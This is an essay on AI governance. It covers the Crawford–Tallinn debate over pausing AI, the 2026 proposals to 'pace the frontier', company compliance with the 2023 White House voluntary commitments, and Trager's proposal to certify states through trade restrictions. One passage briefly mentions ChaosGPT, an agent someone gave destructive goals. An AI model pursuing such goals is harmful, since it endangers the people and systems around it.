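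Crawford has a better example in genetic engineering. In the 1970s, researchers realised that combining DNA from different organisms might create dangerous pathogens. They called a voluntary moratorium on the riskiest experiments until experts could meet. At Asilomar in California in 1975, the experts agreed safety procedures for each level of risk. Crawford praises this moratorium, which was a form of pause. Unlike FLI's, it covered particular experiments, the researchers imposed it on themselves, and they knew what the meeting had to produce before work could resume.

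Tallinn doesn't reject trial and error with weak systems. He welcomed the public's experiments with ChaosGPT, an agent that someone had given destructive goals, because they showed what could go wrong while the model was too incompetent to do much harm. He thought the same experiment might not be safe with a model two generations later. He and Crawford therefore disagree mainly about when failures stop being survivable, and Crawford offers little on that question. In a reply preserved among *All of James Babcock's Comments + Replies*, he called a very sudden takeoff "extremely difficult to reason about", which is a good reason for modesty about forecasts but doesn't make the next large training run safer.

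### Slowing one technology

Crawford agreed that society can steer which technologies it develops. In his exchange with Collier, he complained that people who advocate this seldom work out what to do in a given field, and end up making general calls to slow or stop. He supported thorough testing before release, monitoring afterwards, company policies that tie safeguards to a model's abilities, and better defences against pandemics and cyberattacks. He opposed licences for chips, computing clusters or training runs, and new agencies to approve AI systems.

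Tallinn wanted something close to licences for training runs. He thought governments should act at the training stage because training, like enriching uranium, uses so much energy that they can see it. He compared copying a finished model to the spread of enriched material, which is much harder to stop. He guessed that only three companies were at the frontier, and that perhaps a dozen organisations could train a GPT-5-sized model within two years. If he was right, a rule could be narrow in Crawford's sense, with no effect on ordinary research. Crawford feared what would follow, including a global system for tracking chips and a regulator that approves nothing, as he thinks happened with nuclear power.

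*Many Benefits of AGI Could Still Be Realized In A Pause* (Beren, 2026) proposes a still narrower pause, which would halt work on AI that improves itself but let AI in other fields, such as biology, keep advancing. This matches Tallinn's most feared threshold more closely than the 2023 letter did. Beren accepts that enforcement is the main difficulty. It would be harder than counting training runs because the same general-purpose model can write both billing software and training code for its successor, so inspectors would have to know how each laboratory uses its own systems.

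Crawford has since set out his wider views in *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto*, a book he published online chapter by chapter. On 29 December 2025, he announced that MIT Press would publish a revised version. He now thinks AI might be as big a change as the Industrial Revolution or the invention of agriculture, according to Foresight Institute's *Jason Crawford on How Technology Expands Human Choice and Control*. He still relies heavily on the people who build a technology to judge when it is ready. Tallinn thought AI company leaders were sincere, but doubted that their incentives would let them act accordingly.

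### From a pause to pacing

When Tallinn spoke to Labenz, he thought the letter had a double-digit percentage chance of helping to bring about a pause. No six-month halt followed. In October 2025, FLI's *Statement on Superintelligence* called instead for a ban on developing AI far beyond human ability until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. Unlike the 2023 letter, the statement sets conditions for resuming development, though it doesn't define how much agreement or support would be enough.

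US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill for a moratorium on building data centres. This would restrict computing power for everyday use of AI as well as for training, whereas Tallinn wanted to stop only the largest training runs. Leicht, in *Press Play To Continue*, expects the moratorium would crash the AI market.

In July 2026, more than 1,100 AI company employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. That November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and government power to block risky training in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He also wanted companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to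 help build the next one.

Amodei opposes a general pause, but his waiting period applies at the point Tallinn singled out in 2023, when AI starts work on its successor. It is shorter than the six months FLI first requested, but it would recur with each big advance, so the total delay over several generations could be longer.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). He meant that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. Crawford had warned in 2023 of "bootleggers and Baptists", an old name for alliances between sincere campaigners and businesses that want less competition. This criticism is somewhat persuasive when applied to costly assessments, which a rich company can afford more easily than a new one. It is less persuasive for the waiting period, because the companies with the strongest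 models would have to wait first.

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that they suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Using it would also push laboratories towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results and can make it more capable without improving how well it predicts text.

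## How rules could bind: Robert Trager and the White House commitments

Limits on AI development, including the pacing plans of 2026, do little unless companies keep to them. The US government began by asking companies for voluntary commitments on safety, security and trust. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to these commitments on 21 July 2023, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023). Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined on 12 September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

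Robert Trager's episode came out a month after the first announcement of the White House commitments. The Future of Life Institute's notes for his episode and the other three AI interviews don't mention them. Trager's plan for certifying states would have stronger enforcement than the commitments, because certified states would restrict trade in AI with uncertified ones.

### Eight promises

The companies promised that both their own staff and outsiders would test models before release. WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) describes this testing, called red-teaming, as simulating attacks or misuse in order to prevent them. Testers would check, among other dangers, whether a model could help with biological and chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks. The companies also agreed to share information about risks with governments and each other, protect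 unreleased model weights, reward outsiders who found faults, and report publicly on what their models could and couldn't do. The remaining promises covered ways to identify AI-generated content, research on harm to society, and the use of AI on problems such as climate change.

The July version of the commitments applied only to models more powerful than those already released, such as GPT-4, so a company could avoid any obligation by staying just behind the leader. The September version compared each new model with the signatory's own best, so it also covered companies well behind the frontier.

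The companies faced no penalty for breaking the commitments, which they said they intended to keep until regulation on the same issues came into force. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that the commitments were a valuable first step that must lead to binding rules. Mark Brakel, FLI's director of policy, said that November in Future of Life Institute's *Mark Brakel on the UK AI Summit* that companies may be sincere about safety but have to make a profit to stay in business, so they need enforced rules that apply to their competitors too.

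### Did the companies keep them?

The fullest check is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025). They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the White House's own wording. For example, the commitment on societal risks became four questions, including whether the company protects children. They then searched what each of the 16 companies had published about itself by the end of 2024, and didn't count leaks or press reports. A company earned a point if its documents showed that it had done what it promised, and nothing if the researchers found too little evidence.

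The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six highest scorers all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and each scored at least 60%.

These figures measure what companies disclosed. Companies got points for describing a practice, without any inspection, and no credit for good work they kept private. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required them to publish anything. There are also no scores from before July 2023, so these can't show how much the commitments changed companies' behavior, and WilmerHale noted that many AI companies already did red-teaming. But seventeen months after the first signatures, the public still had no way to confirm much of what the companies had promised.

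The companies scored worst on the security of model weights, averaging 17%. Each of the 16 companies was scored on three questions, and together they earned about eight of the 48 possible points. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned all of those points, and the other 11 companies scored zero. Some of the zeros mean little, because not every signatory develops its own models, and companies have more reason to stay silent about security than about any other subject. But an outsider can't tell whether a silent company is being discreet or careless.

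US officials singled out the weights because they worried about insiders and about theft by foreign states, as GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* explains. The head of the National Security Agency, Paul Nakasone, was among those warning that adversaries such as China might try to steal leading companies' models, and the government had already given the laboratories cybersecurity briefings. Trager and Docker spent nearly eight minutes on security at AI companies. Theft also threatens any scheme that relies on monitoring large training runs, because a thief can skip training and run the finished model with far less compute than it took to create.

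### Certifying states instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), published shortly after the episode, sets out Trager's proposal in full. Two of his eleven co-authors worked at Microsoft, which signed the White House commitments in July.

They argue first that competition pushes companies to spend less on safety and tempts governments to loosen their rules to give local companies an advantage. But companies and governments also have reasons to want common standards. One set of rules is cheaper to follow than fifty, and companies in strict countries want their foreign rivals to face the same burden. A disaster anywhere could also turn the public against the whole industry, as the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima did with nuclear power.

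The paper leaves each state free to choose how it meets a shared minimum standard, and Trager and Docker spent about ten minutes on the benefits of regulatory diversity. Europe, for instance, could keep its stricter privacy rules while agreeing with the United States and China on threats to public safety.

An International AI Organization would write that minimum with national regulators and companies. Trager and colleagues suggest that the minimum might, for example, require three kinds of licence. The first would cover models trained with more than 10^24 operations, a level the biggest training runs had already passed. The second would cover the companies that train those models, and the third would cover data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Operators of these data centres would have to account for every chip, turn away unlicensed developers and report customers who were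 training frontier models.

To be certified, a state must have the required laws and show that it can enforce them. Certified states would then refuse imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states, and could also stop selling those states chips. The co-authors argue that trade law permits this if the restriction protects safety and isn't disguised protectionism.

In the strictest version, a state has to adopt these trade bans before it can be certified. Punishing a rule-breaker normally takes political effort, which each government would rather leave to others. Under this arrangement, the punishment would happen by default, and governments would have to make an effort to stop it.

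### Aircraft, ships and banks

The scheme copies three existing arrangements in which an international body inspects states and leaves others to act on the results.

| Industry | Body that assesses states | Who acts on its findings | What a failing state risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | National regulators, such as the US Federal Aviation Administration | Its airlines lose access to foreign markets |
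| Shipping | International Maritime Organization | Port authorities | Foreign ports delay, detain or turn away its ships |
| Finance | Financial Action Task Force | Governments and banks | A place on a public "grey" or "black" list |

The record is encouraging, though less so than the headline numbers. Civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when governments founded ICAO, to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers rose many thousandfold. Better engines, radar and navigation must account for much of the improvement. The share of countries complying with the Financial Action Task Force's recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, but nobody can measure money laundering well enough to know whether it fell. These examples support the narrower claim that states will change their laws to keep access to a market. Trager and colleagues also cite a study by Steven Hoffman and colleagues,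 which found that treaties with trade provisions were much more likely to achieve their aims.

AI fits the pattern less well at the border. An aircraft has to land where officials can examine it, but a model can be sent anywhere over the internet, and officials can't tell from the shape of a finished car door which AI helped design it. The co-authors accept that software is harder to control than physical goods and say export rules would have to develop further.

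### From refusal to certification

Suppose a mid-sized country has one ambitious AI company and a large car industry. Its government refuses to take part because it expects loose rules to attract developers. The main car markets are in certified states, which stop importing cars made with the local company's AI. The carmakers can switch to a model from a certified country faster than their government can respond, so the AI company loses its best customers at home as well as its exports. If certified states also withhold advanced chips, the company will struggle to train its next model.

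Both industries now want certification. Parliament passes a licensing law with penalties, but hardly anyone in the civil service can examine a training run. The government asks the international body to monitor companies on its behalf but keeps the power to punish them. The paper proposes that the body offer this monitoring to states in this position.

The auditors read the law and then look for evidence that officials enforce it. If they find that a data centre rented chips to an unlicensed developer and nobody acted, the body withholds the certificate and sends help. ICAO did something similar for Kyrgyzstan after an audit in 2016, with experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States coming to train staff. Once the government has penalised the data centre and shown that its inspectors can catch the next offender, it gets its certificate and the import bans no longer apply. Under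 the strict version, it must then impose them on others, so the next country to refuse has one fewer place to sell.

This works because the country needs its foreign customers more than they need it. The United States and China are not in that position. Trager and colleagues concede that if even a few key markets left, others might follow until the strict agreement weakened or collapsed.

### Inspectors, secrets and chips

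A security dilemma arises when one state's precautions look threatening to another. A government might build a heavily guarded computing centre to study dangerous models, and a rival that could not see inside might conclude that the government was racing ahead. Inspection could reassure the rival, but inspectors who examine a frontier model closely may learn how to build one. According to the paper, some states will probably treat monitoring as a chance to learn this.

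Their answer is to keep foreign inspectors out of the leading companies. National regulators would examine domestic developers, and the international body would examine the regulators. That gives the United States and China a reason to consider the scheme, but it makes cheating easier, since each government would be vouching for companies whose success it wants. The paper explains the value of outside monitoring by quoting Hans Blix, who once ran the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), on lifts. A sign saying that the building's owner had inspected the lift might not have "the same credibility", and the same applies to Washington and Beijing vouching for their own companies.

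Secrecy also affects the standards themselves. If one company finds an algorithm that does the same work with a tenth of the compute, a threshold of 10^24 operations becomes ten times too lax for that company. Telling the international body would let it correct the threshold, but could give the discovery to competitors. The paper's model for handling this is the IAEA, which began using national intelligence after the discovery of hidden nuclear sites in Iraq and limited access to that intelligence to a few staff bound by confidentiality agreements. Its co-authors still expect some states to hold back information that others need.

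Chips are easier to track than algorithms because they are physical objects that can be in only one place at a time. A small number of suppliers make the most advanced ones. With a register that gave each chip a unique identity, regulators could see where large training runs could happen and check that a developer had used the hardware it declared. A developer might split a run between several data centres, each too small to need a licence, which is one reason to make operators report what their customers are doing. These measures don't help much against stolen weights or methods that need fewer chips.

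### Early rules, cheating and armies

Governments might write rules for AI before they understand it, and Trager and Docker spent nine minutes discussing the track record of such anticipatory regulation. The paper recommends agreeing on the institutions first, adding standards only where there is enough consensus, and revising them often. It proposes settling the structure within six months of a global summit, and notes that 52 governments negotiated ICAO's founding convention in about a month in 1944. But those governments had similar interests in safe aviation, and the co-authors admit that the leading powers' interests in AI diverge. If takeoff lasts three years, Davidson's median, negotiations that met the six-month deadline would still take up a sixth of that time.

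The scheme would use audits and the loss of market access against a state that cheats. Certified states could also run their own checks, as the United States does in aviation. These measures should work against a government that neglects its inspectors, because neglect leaves evidence. They are weaker against a capable government that hides a single project, particularly if it also supplies the chips or models that everyone else wants.

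The scheme excludes military AI. Trager and colleagues defend this by arguing that arms control is slow and that private companies lead the field: in 2022 American firms invested about $47 billion in AI, compared with roughly $3 billion from the US government. They also think that civilian rules could serve as a trial for military ones. Starting with civilian AI is sensible, but the paper defines it by who controls the work, so a government could avoid inspection by placing a frontier project under its defence ministry. Later laws have the same gap. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) describes exemptions for defence and national security across its sample, and notes that the rules governing those fields are often unpublished.

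### Laws since 2023

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, two days before Britain's AI Safety Summit. Brakel said on the Future of Life Institute's podcast that it required companies to red-team their models and share the results with the US government, and to report large training runs by foreign customers. He thought its design was flawed because it gave most of the work to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which has no enforcement powers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but Wang and colleagues point out that nobody cancelled the voluntary commitments, some of which the order had made compulsory.

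At the summit, 28 countries, including China, endorsed a statement on potentially catastrophic risks from AI. The summit didn't create an agency or any binding law, and Brakel said later summits would have to do so.

Binding rules came from the European Union and some US states. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, and its developer must test it, report serious incidents and protect it against theft, or face fines. Developers of the largest models sold in Europe are therefore legally required to secure their model weights, the promise on which the White House signatories scored worst. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires the biggest developers to publish their safety frameworks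 and report critical incidents. New York passed a similar law that December.

Trager's scheme assumed that the leading AI countries would regulate at home first and then harmonise their rules. The US federal government has moved in the opposite direction. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws and directed the Justice Department to challenge them in court.

No international body certifies states for AI safety, and no country makes AI imports depend on such a certificate. Two existing policies resemble parts of the plan. The EU restricts access to its market, but it assesses developers and products, wherever they come from, rather than their home governments. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips, but it targets countries mainly because they are rivals, so a Chinese promise to adopt strict safety laws would not by itself lift the restrictions.

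Other countries could still start a certification club without the United States, and the paper allows for a small group to go first. But their import ban would cut them off from American models, which are the strongest available, and would hurt their own businesses before it hurt American developers.
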